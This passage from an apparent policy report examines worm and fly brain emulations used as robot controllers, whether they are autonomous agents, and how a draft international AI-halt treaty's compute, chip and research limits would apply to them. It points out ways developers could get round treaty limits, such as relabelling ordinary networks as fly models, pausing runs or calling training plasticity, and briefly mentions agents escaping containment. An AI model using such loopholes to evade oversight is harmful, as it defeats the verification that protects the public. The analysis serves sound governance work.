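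There is little reason to credit the fly's wiring for the robot's walking. Guan and colleagues received the network already trained, with no record of the training or of how its connections were derived from the fly map. The core has 101,263 connections, but another 230,976 weights carry the robot's sensor readings directly to every unit, including the units labeled as motor neurons, which drive the joints. In a fly, outside signals would have to travel through the wiring to reach the motor neurons. When Guan and colleagues erased the network's activity before each step, the robot fell within 1.3 seconds in all 21 runs. This shows that the controller needs a memory of the last few moments, but any network with feedback connections has one. Nobody has trained a matching network without the fly labels, and such a network might walk just as well.

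The case shows how hard it can be for inspectors under a moratorium to check what an "animal" controller contains. A developer could attach neuron labels to an ordinary trained network and call it a fly model, and an inspector with only the finished network could not easily tell it from a real one.

*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) added laser range readings to FLYNN, a navigation network structured like the fly's brain, and compared it with two standard image networks. FLYNN needed 4.60 times less arithmetic per step than one and 2.94 times less than the other. It coped especially well with a total loss of vision, unfamiliar textures and flicker, though one of the standard networks did better when only the left eye failed. The estimated energy savings were well short of a factor of ten, and the paper lists training with several random seeds and tests on hardware as necessary next steps.

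The third project, *FlyCNS* (Zhang, Lin and Lu, September 2026), takes a single ratio from the fly. It simulates a four-legged robot in which each leg has its own small controller that exchanges messages with a central coordinator. Each message takes 1,028 bits, so sending all eight takes 8,224 bits per step, and the robot has to learn which ones to skip.

To guide it, Zhang and colleagues turned to the map of a fly's brain and nerve cord. They made one table of the connections from leg senses to the neurons that carry signals up to the brain, and another of the connections from descending neurons to leg motor neurons. For each table they calculated an "effective rank",

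r = exp(−Σ q_j ln q_j)

where the q_j are the table's singular values, scaled to add up to 1. Each table has three of these, so r runs from 1, if all the connections follow a single pattern, to 3, if three independent patterns are equally strong. The upward table's share of the total came to 0.554 and the downward table's to 0.446. During training, a small penalty discouraged the robot from dividing its messages in any other proportion. Reinforcement learning determined everything else, including what the messages contained.

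With a nominal budget of 25 percent of full communication, FlyCNS scored 0.882 out of 1 for following the simulator's commands. A generic learned scheme scored 0.436, and a fixed schedule of messages scored 0.547. Two controllers with no communication limit scored about 0.93 each. One was an ordinary centralized controller, and the other had separate leg controllers that sent every message.

But the robot's messages didn't follow the fly's ratio. In those tests only 44 percent of the traffic went up and 56 percent went down, nearly the reverse of the fly's proportions, while the generic scheme's split was almost even. The penalty was too weak to prevent this. At a 44/56 split, it comes to

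0.01 × [0.44 ln(0.44/0.554) + 0.56 ln(0.56/0.446)] ≈ 0.0003

which is a very gentle push. Some other difference in how the networks were built or trained probably explains most of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues could check by training the same robot with the ratio reversed, but they report no run with any other ratio.

### From the worm to Liquid AI

Engineers have spent longer trying to turn models of the worm's brain into useful controllers, and the controllers that kept less of the worm's biology could do more.

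Members of the OpenWorm project put a model of the worm's whole nervous system in a Lego robot, which turned to avoid hitting walls. In *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered that robot's obstacle avoidance inadequate and built a more detailed model for a robot with 12 telescoping legs around a spherical base. Their model has all 302 neurons. They estimated the strength of each neuron's ion channels from gene activity and took the synapses' signs and weights from a public database. They left out gap junctions and made the neurons spike, which most worm neurons don't seem to do.

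Hu and colleagues then stimulated one sensory neuron after another to see which motor neurons responded. They kept the pathways that gave a clear response and wrote rules to connect them to the robot. One set converts the robot's situation into a current in a sensory neuron, and another converts the motor neurons' activity into movement. The robot moved as intended both in simulation and in physical tests. However, one of its tasks was a version of foraging, and all the sensory neurons in the chosen pathways respond to touch, so the designers had to write rules that gave the signals a new meaning. The worm network works like a set of switches, so a much shorter program could probably replace it.

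In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner (2018) kept a small part of the worm's wiring, the circuit that makes it back away when someone taps its dish, and retrained it. A search program changed the properties of the neurons and synapses until the circuit could do a different task. After training in simulation, the circuit parked a real rover along a set path, and it did as well as standard deep networks on the tasks Lechner tried. The circuit has so few neurons that a person can work out what each one does, which was much of its appeal.

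In 2020, Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues published a network that steers a car with 19 control neurons and no longer copies any specific worm circuit. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes what the design keeps from the worm. Signals flow from sensory neurons to interneurons, then to command neurons with many loops among them, and finally to motor neurons. About 90 percent of the possible connections are missing, as in the worm. The neurons follow continuous equations that researchers first developed for the nervous systems of small animals. These neurons are called "liquid" because their speed of response changes with their input.

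The network could drive on roads it had not seen before and handled noisy images well. The number 19 is a bit misleading because it leaves out a separate image network that first converts the camera's pictures into a few useful signals. Hu and colleagues add that the system works only in fairly simple driving situations.

Hasani, Lechner and two colleagues later founded Liquid AI, which sells small, efficient AI models that can run on devices such as phones and laptops. Its LFM2 language models, released in 2025, are built mainly from short convolutions, which combine neighboring words, and attention, the central mechanism in most large language models. They contain no worm circuit, and their closest remnant of one is that the convolutions adjust to their input, somewhat as the liquid neurons did. Many networks with no connection to worms do that too.

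### What an engineer would choose

An ordinary trained network would be a better choice than any of these systems for controlling a robot, a vehicle or a weapon. According to Guan and colleagues, Radosavovic and colleagues used a standard transformer to make a physical humanoid walk in 2023, while the fly-based humanoid of 2026 has walked only in simulation. FlyGM learned from a standard network, and FlyCNS performs slightly worse than one with no communication limit. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the skeptical assessment from the first section, predicts that human emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work either.

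Engineers can also build small controllers without a connectome. This weakens the case for choosing an animal's design for its small size, which might otherwise matter for cheap drones or under a limit on computing power. Guan and colleagues list a simulated four-legged robot that walks with the help of eight artificial neurons, and a simulated two-legged one that uses six oscillators. As with the 19-neuron driver, these counts leave out other parts of the system.

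An untrained worm or fly emulation is close to harmless as a controller. It can't take instructions, it has few behaviors, and most of its coordination comes from programs that people wrote separately. A retrained version is about as dangerous as any other trained network with the same abilities. FlyGM's results suggest that real wiring can make training somewhat more effective, but the danger would come mainly from what someone trained the network to do. Whether that training would be lawful depends on the terms of the halt.

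### Does emulation research mostly help AI?

A different worry is that emulation research could reveal how brains learn, and that AI developers would use the knowledge without ever running an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay from 2026, makes the general argument roughly like this:

1. Researchers won't jump from nothing to a complete human emulation. For years they will have only partial emulations, and tools for making them.
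2. A complete emulation is powerful, so some of the partial ones will be powerful too.
3. AI developers need only the parts of the brain that make it capable. A safe emulation also needs the parts that make a person humane, and missing even a few could be disastrous.
4. AI developers are better at turning such parts into products, so they will get there first.

On this view, emulation research is harmful until it has almost completely succeeded, and it will probably stall before then. Using training to fill gaps in the data makes the problem worse, because it is much easier to train a model to be useful than to be human. Researchers could try to stay safe by omitting the slow processes behind learning, but the author expects the resulting emulation to be accurate for only about a minute and no more useful than a language model.

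Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, disagrees about one part of this research, the mapping of the adult cortex. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he compares the adult cortex to a trained neural network. A map of its connections mostly shows the parameters that training produced, and gives only indirect information about the learning algorithm. Similarly, a complete list of a language model's weights would give only indirect information about how to train a better one.

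Byrnes thinks mapping would be much more useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of specialized circuits for things like hunger and social instincts. Knowing how these circuits make people care about each other might help researchers build AI that cares about people too. In a 2026 exchange below *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes says a large map would add little risk because small studies have already measured most of what it could reveal about how the cortex learns. Byrnes's concern is how an animal figures out something new, because language models are already very good at applying what is known.

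The two sides partly agree. Byrnes also thinks a project to emulate humans would probably do more harm than good. His *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* argues that nobody is likely to upload a brain without first understanding how it works. That understanding would probably be enough to build brain-like AI. The essay says its argument is not mainly about projects that only map wiring, and expresses uncertainty about whether those would help AI.

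The fly and worm controllers support the essay on one point, that ideas move quickly from neuroscience to AI. Zhang and colleagues released a robot paper based on the brain-and-nerve-cord map within months of the map's publication in *Nature*, and the worm helped inspire a company. Liu and colleagues say they want to extract the worm's principles for AI instead of copying its anatomy. They shrink its network to 122 nodes by merging neurons that do similar jobs.

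However, these controllers took mostly layout from the brains. FlyGM, FlyCNS and Lechner's circuit all learned through ordinary imitation, reinforcement learning or search, and none of them uses a learning rule from an animal. None needed an emulation either. FlyGM needed a map, FlyCNS needed one ratio from a map, and Lechner's circuit needed only a rough plan that the 1986 worm connectome could have supplied. We would expect this from Byrnes's argument, although these are small brains and the essay's author could fairly reply that the dangerous parts come later.

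Byrnes's comparison with a trained network also fits insects less well. A fly is born with much of its wiring, so evolution has done a large part of the "training," and an engineer can reuse the result without knowing how the fly learns. That may be why FlyGM beats its rewired control. So a map can transfer some ability directly, but here the gain was a few degrees of accuracy in a task a standard network could already do.

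Adding plasticity to the fly model changes little. Asis and Minnick and colleagues added a kind of odor learning that researchers already knew about from living flies, and it is far too simple to interest a company that trains large models.

A mouse could be different. Its connectome alone would still mostly record what that mouse or its ancestors had learned, but a model that could learn the location of a new platform in the water maze by changing its own synapses would contain a working version of a mammal's learning algorithm. AI developers could copy the model, enlarge it and train it on other tasks, perhaps without fully understanding it. One commenter on the essay, who favors starting with flies and mice, thinks an emulated mouse would almost certainly never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. That seems right, but it doesn't address the risk of developers copying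 the model. The same commenter accepts that emulating a monkey might reveal learning algorithms that an AI company could take.

There is plenty of money for such an attempt. In June 2026 the startup Flourish raised $500 million to develop brain-inspired AI that uses much less power than large language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). A new learning algorithm from the brain would be worth even more under a halt that closed off the usual ways of improving AI, particularly if the algorithm needed little computing power. The learning rules of a working mouse model would then be a more serious risk than the emulated mouse itself, and publishing them could not be undone.

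## Are these models autonomous agents?

People worry about a fly brain running in a computer partly because they picture an agent with goals of its own. Whether the worm and fly models are agents depends heavily on the definition. One well-known definition includes the simulated walking flies, but it also includes thermostats. Another excludes all of the models, along with ordinary robots.

### Four accounts of agency

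*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) distinguishes autonomous agents from ordinary software. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own ...", and affects what it senses later by acting. The system doesn't have to learn. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A spell checker usually fails for the same reasons, but one that watches a person type and corrects mistakes as they appear might qualify.

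Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, explains that having an "agenda" requires only a drive, which can come from evolution or from a designer. A thermostat's designer builds in one drive, which is to keep the temperature within a range.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, object that most definitions, including this one, rely on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They set three conditions of their own:

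- Individuality: the system's own activity makes it a distinct thing, so nobody else has to decide where it ends and its surroundings begin.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity, and does not merely undergo outside forces.
- Normativity: the system regulates its activity according to norms, so that it can succeed or fail by a standard of its own.

A very simple cell-like system can meet all three conditions, for instance by pumping ions out through its membrane so that it doesn't burst. An ordinary robot fails the first condition, because its designers and observers decide what counts as the robot. The conditions do not include being alive, as Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, so an artificial system could meet them in principle.

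Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a test that an experimenter could run. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse steps left or right on ice and lands where it intended with probability p = 0.75. Otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left the rest of the time. A mouse that steps right therefore finds cheese with probability

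pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

while a mouse that steps left finds it with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and p falls to 0.25, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns from repeated trials will start stepping left, but a clockwork mouse built to step right will keep stepping right.

A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Likewise, they count the process of training a network by reinforcement learning as an agent, but usually not the finished network, because its policy no longer changes.

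Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, are more interested in degrees of agency than in a dividing line. They rate systems from 0 to 5 on four scales:

- Autonomy is how much the system does without supervision.
- Efficacy is how much it can change its environment, and how much that environment matters. A system with a limited set of actions scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it can affect the world only through people, and 3 if it acts physically.
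- Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating new goals without limit.
- Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle.

In that order, the Go-playing program AlphaGo scores 3, 1, 2 and 1, and a Waymo self-driving car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2.

### Where the accounts disagree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have not rated any brain models, so the ratings in the last column of the table are based on how they rated AlphaGo. They gave AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves without human oversight.

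| Model | Senses and acts in pursuit of an agenda | Individuality, asymmetry and its own norms | Adapts its policy | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | No | No | No | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| BAAIWorm | Yes | No | No | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Fly brain model without a body | No | No | No | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Eon fly | Yes | No | No | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Untrained fly, fixed synapses | Yes | No | No | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
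| Untrained fly, with learning | Yes | No | Partly | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Future mouse that learns, in simulation | Yes | Probably not | Yes | 3, 1, 2, 2 |

Under each account, the models that have no closed loop are not autonomous agents. The bodiless fly model works much like the payroll program, and OpenWorm's body sends nothing back to its sensory neurons.

Definitions of an autonomous agent differ on whether BAAIWorm and the two embodied flies qualify. Franklin and Graesser's requires only a drive, whoever supplied it, and a loop in which the system's actions affect what it senses next. Which part of the system produces the behavior doesn't matter much either, since they allow agents to contain smaller agents. The simulated fly body's walking controller has its own reflexes for correcting stumbles, so it might count as an agent even with no brain attached.

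Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions exclude all of these models, because the simulated animals exist for as long as someone runs the program, whatever the animals do. The Eon fly eats banana, but Eon Systems acknowledges that the model largely lacks internal state. The fly can't get hungry, and it would carry on in the same way if it never found food.

The fly models also do poorly on asymmetry, since their neurons start out silent and fire only when a program stimulates them. One exception is the loop in the smell pathway of Minnick and colleagues' unmodified network, which keeps itself going once it starts. But Barandiaran and colleagues want activity to come from the whole system, not an isolated part. They mention the tremors of Parkinson's disease as a hard case, and this loop looks more like a tremor than an action.

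A mouse model would probably not be an autonomous agent either, however well it learned, because its existence would still depend on its operators. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025), however, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy and includes a sensorimotor kind. A mouse model might have this kind of agency, even without a metabolism, if its habits sustained themselves through use.

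Failing these conditions is a poor guide to what a system can do. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply them to large language models and conclude that these models aren't autonomous agents either. A language model isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals, and is only partly the source of its interactions. The paper also warns that people who dismiss language models as mere statistical machinery overlook real risks.

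### The untrained fly, step by step

Minnick and colleagues' fly model is the most useful case, because they tested it with and without its senses, and with and without learning.

Replayed leg commands almost never took the fly to an odor source, while a fly with working senses usually got there from the same rotated start. In an arena with a wall, flies whose visual signal for approaching objects was switched off mostly got stuck at the wall.

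A simplified equation shows what the feedback does. Let θ be the angle between the fly's heading and the direction of the odor source. The steering rule turns the fly at roughly

dθ/dt = −k v sin θ

where k is a positive constant and v is the valence, the network's balance between approach and avoidance. The actual rule is closer to all-or-nothing, but it has the same stable heading. When v is positive, any drift away from the source produces a turn back toward it. In the replays the turning no longer depended on θ, so the fly could not correct the 30-degree error it started with.

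Feedback of this kind is enough for Franklin and Graesser. It is weaker than adapting a policy, because it changes the fly's movements and leaves the rule that produces them alone. Suppose an experimenter swapped the connections to the left and right legs, so that a command to turn left produced a right turn. The equation would become

dθ/dt = +k v sin θ

and the stable heading would now point directly away from the source. The fly would still smell the odor and respond to it in every cycle, but each response would make things worse. Nothing in the fixed network registers whether the fly is getting closer, so the error would last as long as the simulation. Nobody has reported this experiment, but the result follows from the steering rule.

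In the version of the network that can associate an odor with punishment, training changed v from positive to negative, and the fly began to turn away. Its policy changed because of what happened to it, which is at least close to what Kenton and colleagues require.

The change is very limited, though. The learning rule can weaken synapses but never strengthen them, so if the odor later became harmless, the fly would keep avoiding it. The punishment signal comes from the program, so the fly also couldn't learn to cope with swapped legs unless someone arranged a suitable punishment.

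Kenton and colleagues' formal procedure includes a stricter check. The experimenter removes the effects of the system's actions and then changes the consequences. An agent's policy should not respond to that change, because its actions no longer affect the outcome. If the simulated fly were held still in a cloud of odor and the punishment switched on, its synapses would weaken anyway, since the learning rule depends on the odor neurons, the output neurons and the punishment signal, not on what the fly did. By this check, the learned avoidance would not count as a decision. The check is probably too strict for animals, because real flies also learn to avoid an odor that comes with electric shocks they can't escape. It seems fairest to say that these models are partly autonomous agents.

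The answer also depends on what counts as "the fly". In the equation, the program supplies k and the direction of the turn. The neurons supply only v, which a constant can replace with little loss. If the neurons alone are the candidate agent, and the steering rule is part of their environment, there is hardly any evidence that they seek odors. Kenton and colleagues warn that whether their method finds an agent may depend on which variables the experimenter uses to describe the system, and in how much detail.

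Russell and Norvig write in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning (quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, 2026). The untrained fly model relies on its designers' knowledge of which way to turn, and to that extent lacks autonomy. An inspector who wants to know what such a model can do therefore has to examine the network, the interface and the body together.

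### A thermostat would also pass

Franklin and Graesser accept thermostats and bacteria as agents, so skeptics can reply that passing their test means very little. Franklin and Graesser mostly agree, and say that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful without further requirements. A law that applied to everything meeting their definition would cover many household devices.

But the objection doesn't show that the fly models are harmless. A heat-seeking missile also has a sensor, a feedback loop and one fixed goal. It would fail Kenton and colleagues' test for the same reason as the thermostat, since it would miss every time if someone reversed its fins. The missile is still dangerous because of the body its feedback loop controls.

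Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale roughly captures some of this. A thermostat scores 3 because it acts on the physical world, while the Eon fly scores 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give a 3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, when it has tools that let it operate a computer. The thermostat's score illustrates why they describe the scale as a heuristic that needs a closer look at each system.

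### An agent in a simulated world

A second objection is that a simulated fly may not be an agent because everything it acts on, such as the banana it eats and the sand it walks on, is simulated. Some definitions support this. Franklin and Graesser quote one by Brustoloni that requires purposeful action in the real world, which would exclude every simulated animal. But their own definition explicitly allows artificial environments, and they count artificial-life programs that exist only on a computer as agents.

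For a regulator, the more important issue is whether the model will stay in its simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that systems in fully contained environments may need only basic controls, but they also note that safety researchers worry highly capable agents could escape. The fly models have no means of escaping. In each cycle, Minnick and colleagues' interface sends the simulated body six numbers, which set the size of each leg's movements and can't affect anything outside the simulation.

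People can easily move a model out of its simulation, though. Engineers have already run worm models in a Lego robot and a physical 12-legged robot. A six-legged robot with its own walking controller could use the six numbers from the fly model, and the engineer would mainly have to replace the simulated senses with real ones. The robot might work badly, but the model's efficacy score would rise from 1 to 3 without any change to its synapses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise argue that, in AI generally, one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings.

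The objection is therefore right about the fly models as they run today, but it describes how people use the models rather than the models themselves. Their confinement is a good reason for light rules only while it lasts.

### What matters to a regulator

Learning matters most, because a model that learns can come to do things that nobody tested. The best evidence would come from changing what the model's actions do, such as by swapping its legs or moving the hidden platform in the mouse's water maze, and checking whether it recovers. Looking for plasticity in the code is useful but not sufficient, because a model can sometimes learn without changing its weights. A language model can learn from one or two examples in its instructions this way, using its ongoing activity to hold the information. No worm or fly model has shown anything like this, but a model of a much larger brain might.

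Any test of whether a model is an agent also has to count training from outside. Kenton and colleagues' reasoning implies that a frozen network and the process that trains it can together form an agent, even when the network alone isn't one. If a company retrains its fly controller every week, the controller's behavior will adapt even though its synapses never change while it runs.

The range of goals in current models is limited to at most one goal or a few fixed responses, and nobody can assign the Eon fly a task. A mouse emulation that could learn to find any location where it had received a reward would be much easier to direct, since its operator could choose the location. It would also be harder to evaluate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that testers can evaluate a system with a simple goal by comparing its instructions with its output, while complex goals may involve long plans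 and trade-offs that people struggle to judge.

A regulator also needs to know the model's reach, meaning what its outputs control. A system with reach can do harm even if it lacks the other properties, as the missile shows. An emulated mouse that learns well inside a sealed simulation can do little direct harm, although developers might still copy its learning rules. Reach can change quickly, so a rule about it has to apply whenever someone connects a model to something new, not only when someone builds it.

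Several properties that make a demonstration look impressive should count for little in assessing a model. One is a closed loop, which even thermostats have. Another is running without supervision, which alone gives a simulated fly the same autonomy score as AlphaGo. Resemblance to an animal also doesn't make a model more dangerous.

Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions are also a poor guide to danger, because a system can meet none of them and still be very capable. They may be more relevant to a model's welfare, since a system with norms of its own comes closer to being something that can be benefited or harmed.

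## What the draft agreement would permit, monitor or ban

MIRI's technical governance team wrote the draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and restrict some research. The team describes the numbers in the draft as best guesses and acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

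The draft agreement would probably permit every worm and fly model in this report without requiring anyone's approval. The legality of future mouse models would depend less on computing power than on how officials interpret the agreement's definition of training and its restrictions on research.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. This version is stricter about research than the later draft but looser about chips.

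### Which models would count as AI

Scher and colleagues define AI broadly. Any computer program that has to think, plan or learn would count, and so would one that takes actions in "physical, social or cyber domains". The definition also includes systems that work under unpredictable conditions or learn from experience.

A worm model that steers a Lego robot would count as AI because it acts in the physical world. The simulated flies and BAAIWorm are harder to classify because they move only simulated bodies. "Cyber" usually refers to computer networks, but an official could interpret it broadly enough to include a simulated environment. There is a stronger case for counting a fly model that learns to avoid an odor, since it learns from experience. The case is weakest for OpenWorm and the fly brain model without a body. They calculate how neurons would respond to stimulation, which is more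 like making a forecast than performing a task.

Scher and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad, and they want to refine it to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. They don't limit it to machine learning because researchers might then invent other kinds of AI to get around the agreement. An exemption for everything called a brain model would create the same loophole for systems like the humanoid controller with fly neuron labels.

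If a brain emulation counted as AI, it would fall under the training limits, and the research clause would be more likely to apply. That classification alone would not make it illegal. The chip rules would apply regardless of what the chips were running.

### Training, running and learning

The draft sorts training runs into three bands by the total FLOP they use:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train an AI without oversight or approval.
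- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit the code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. For scale, the language model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴.

Any further training of an AI that already existed when the agreement took effect would count as "post-training", for which the ban would start at a lower threshold, 10²³. This threshold would apply to a company that retrained one of today's fly controllers.

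The web version has the same numbers but less strict rules for the middle band. It has no list of approved techniques, and it would let a developer go ahead if the international agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days.

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters through gradient descent "or other search/learning methods". Running a finished model is not training, so a fly model with fixed synapses could run indefinitely without using any of its training allowance. Fitting a model is training if the model counts as AI. In that case, the gradient descent that set BAAIWorm's synaptic weights would be a training run, and so, arguably, would a search for the single synapse strength W in Shiu and colleagues' fly model, though it would use very little computing.

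Plasticity blurs this line, because a model with plasticity changes its own parameters while it runs. The word "optimizes" suggests that training has to be directed at some measure of performance, and a rule that weakens a synapse whenever two signals coincide is not. But the definition explicitly includes learning methods. Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues exclude prompting from the methods used to create frontier models because it doesn't change the parameters. That reason doesn't apply to plasticity. If plasticity were exempt, a developer could avoid the limits by building the training algorithm into the model and calling it plasticity. So plasticity probably should count as training, but the text is ambiguous.

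If plasticity does count, officials would also have to decide when a run begins and ends. An ordinary training run finishes, but an emulated mouse might go on learning for as long as someone kept it running. Operators could avoid the limit by pausing the model if the count restarted after every pause. If the count never restarted, a model could eventually become illegal just because it had been running for long enough.

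### How long it would take to reach the limits

How soon this could happen depends on the size of the brain. At the density of the MICrONS cube, about 4,400 synapses per neuron, a mouse's 70 million neurons would have about 310 billion synapses. A mouse model with simple point neurons is assumed here to need 10¹⁴ FLOP for each second of brain activity, or about 325 operations per synapse. The table uses the same number of operations per synapse for the fly, with the 54.5 million synapses in the FlyWire map, and for a human brain with 100 trillion synapses. All the models are assumed to run in real time and store each synapse in 4 bytes.

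| Brain | FLOP per second | FLOP per day | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Memory for synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 18,000 years | 0.2 GB |
| Mouse | 10¹⁴ | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 years | 1,230 GB |
| Human | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 3.6 days | 400,000 GB |

So even if everything a learning mouse model did counted as training, it could run for longer than most mice live before it needed approval. A faster model, or many copies that pooled what they learned, would need approval sooner. One hundred such copies would need it after 12 days.

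These figures are rough. A program that performed one operation on every mouse synapse every millisecond would use about three times as much computing and reach 10²² FLOP in about a year. Simulating detailed neurons takes much more computing. The mouse cortex simulation on the Fugaku supercomputer took 32 seconds of computing per simulated second. If Fugaku ran at its benchmark speed of roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, simulating about 13 minutes of cortical activity would take 10²² FLOP. That simulation has no plasticity, though, so none of its computing would count as training.

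The definition would matter greatly for a human emulation. If its learning counted and the total carried over from day to day, even the simple version in the table would enter the monitored band within four days and reach the ban after about a year, or in about ten weeks at five times human speed. People who hope to use a halt to build human emulations would need the coalition to settle this question first.

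Fitting a mouse model could also take a lot of computing. Training a network takes roughly three times as much computing as running it, because the program also has to calculate how each parameter should change. One pass through ten hours of recordings would therefore take about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and about 900 passes would reach 10²². A model with detailed neurons would reach 10²² with a much shorter fit. Above that level, the team could use only techniques on the approved list, which might not include a method invented for spiking neurons.

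The draft agreement would treat unauthorized AI development above the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, even if the team produced only a mouse brain emulation.

### FlyGM's training

FlyGM, the walking controller built on the fly's wiring diagram, is the clearest case of training among the current models. Jin and colleagues report using Nvidia A100 chips with 80 GB of memory, but not how many or for how long. One can still estimate an upper limit on the training compute from the network's design.

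Each of the four passes through the wiring in a control step requires a multiplication and an addition per connection for each of the 32 numbers in a neuron's state. Treating all 54.5 million synapses as separate connections, which overstates the work, gives

54.5 million × 32 × 2 × 4 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Doubling this figure allows for the rest of the network, and tripling the result accounts for training, giving about 10¹¹ FLOP per training example. A billion examples would take 10²⁰ FLOP, 1 percent of the monitoring threshold. Jin and colleagues would have needed about 100 billion examples to reach it.

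The hardware suggests the same conclusion. At its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, a single A100 would need about a year to reach 10²² FLOP, and a server with eight of them would need 46 days. Chips run networks like FlyGM well below top speed because they spend much of their time fetching data from memory. FlyGM's training would therefore almost certainly have been legal without approval.

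### The limit on chips

The draft would also require any cluster that exceeds either the computing speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 GB to be in a monitored facility. The web version limits only speed.

A fly model fits easily on one chip. A mouse model could plausibly take up 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, depending on how compactly its programmers stored the synapses, and would fill 13 to 25 H100s. Schons's estimate of about 20 GPUs falls within that range.

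The limit works out to about 4.2 bytes per mouse synapse. Of the 32 bits in 4 bytes, a program would need 27 to identify which of the 70 million neurons receives the signal, leaving five to record one of 32 strengths. This might be enough for a model with fixed synapses. A model that learns would probably need finer steps in strength and some record of each synapse's recent activity, which would put it over the limit. The memory rule would therefore tend to cover mouse models that can learn, although the drafters meant it to prevent people from secretly spreading AI training over many small clusters.

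Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition might later need to lower the limit to 8 H100-equivalents. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which is too little for either kind of mouse model unless programmers could store each synapse in about two bytes. Under the web version, which limits only speed, both kinds would be far below the threshold, because 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is about a tenth of what one H100 can do.

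The memory rule would also affect ordinary neuroscience laboratories. Sixteen of the A100s that Jin and colleagues used have exactly 1,280 GB of memory but are only about as fast as five H100s. A laboratory with 17 of them in one building would have to put them under monitoring, whether it used them to train a fly brain emulation or to analyze brain scans.

The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, so the Fugaku simulation would have to run at a monitored site. It would still be legal, since monitoring is meant to catch prohibited uses such as large training runs. However, the coalition could slow down the connections between chips to hinder AI training, which usually needs faster connections than running an AI does. Zanichelli and colleagues list connection speed and memory as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains, so slower connections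 could make a large brain simulation impractical even though it was legal.

### Restricted research

The research clause is harder to apply, because it depends on what a piece of research might lead to. The draft would restrict "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or greatly reduce the computing it needs
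- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or for evading the training limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the coalition's technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that researchers could continue it under monitoring. Countries would have to stop their researchers from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications would remain legal, and the draft encourages work on medical diagnosis and "robotics for specific tasks".

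Nothing in this list covers simulating a worm or a fly to find out how its nervous system works. FlyGM would probably qualify as robotics for a specific task. But Jin and colleagues also suggest that developers could adapt network designs from evolved brains instead of inventing them, and that this might help AI learn from less data. FlyGM did learn to imitate its teacher in fewer training steps than the networks they compared it with. If the same approach made general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, it would fall under the first item on the list.

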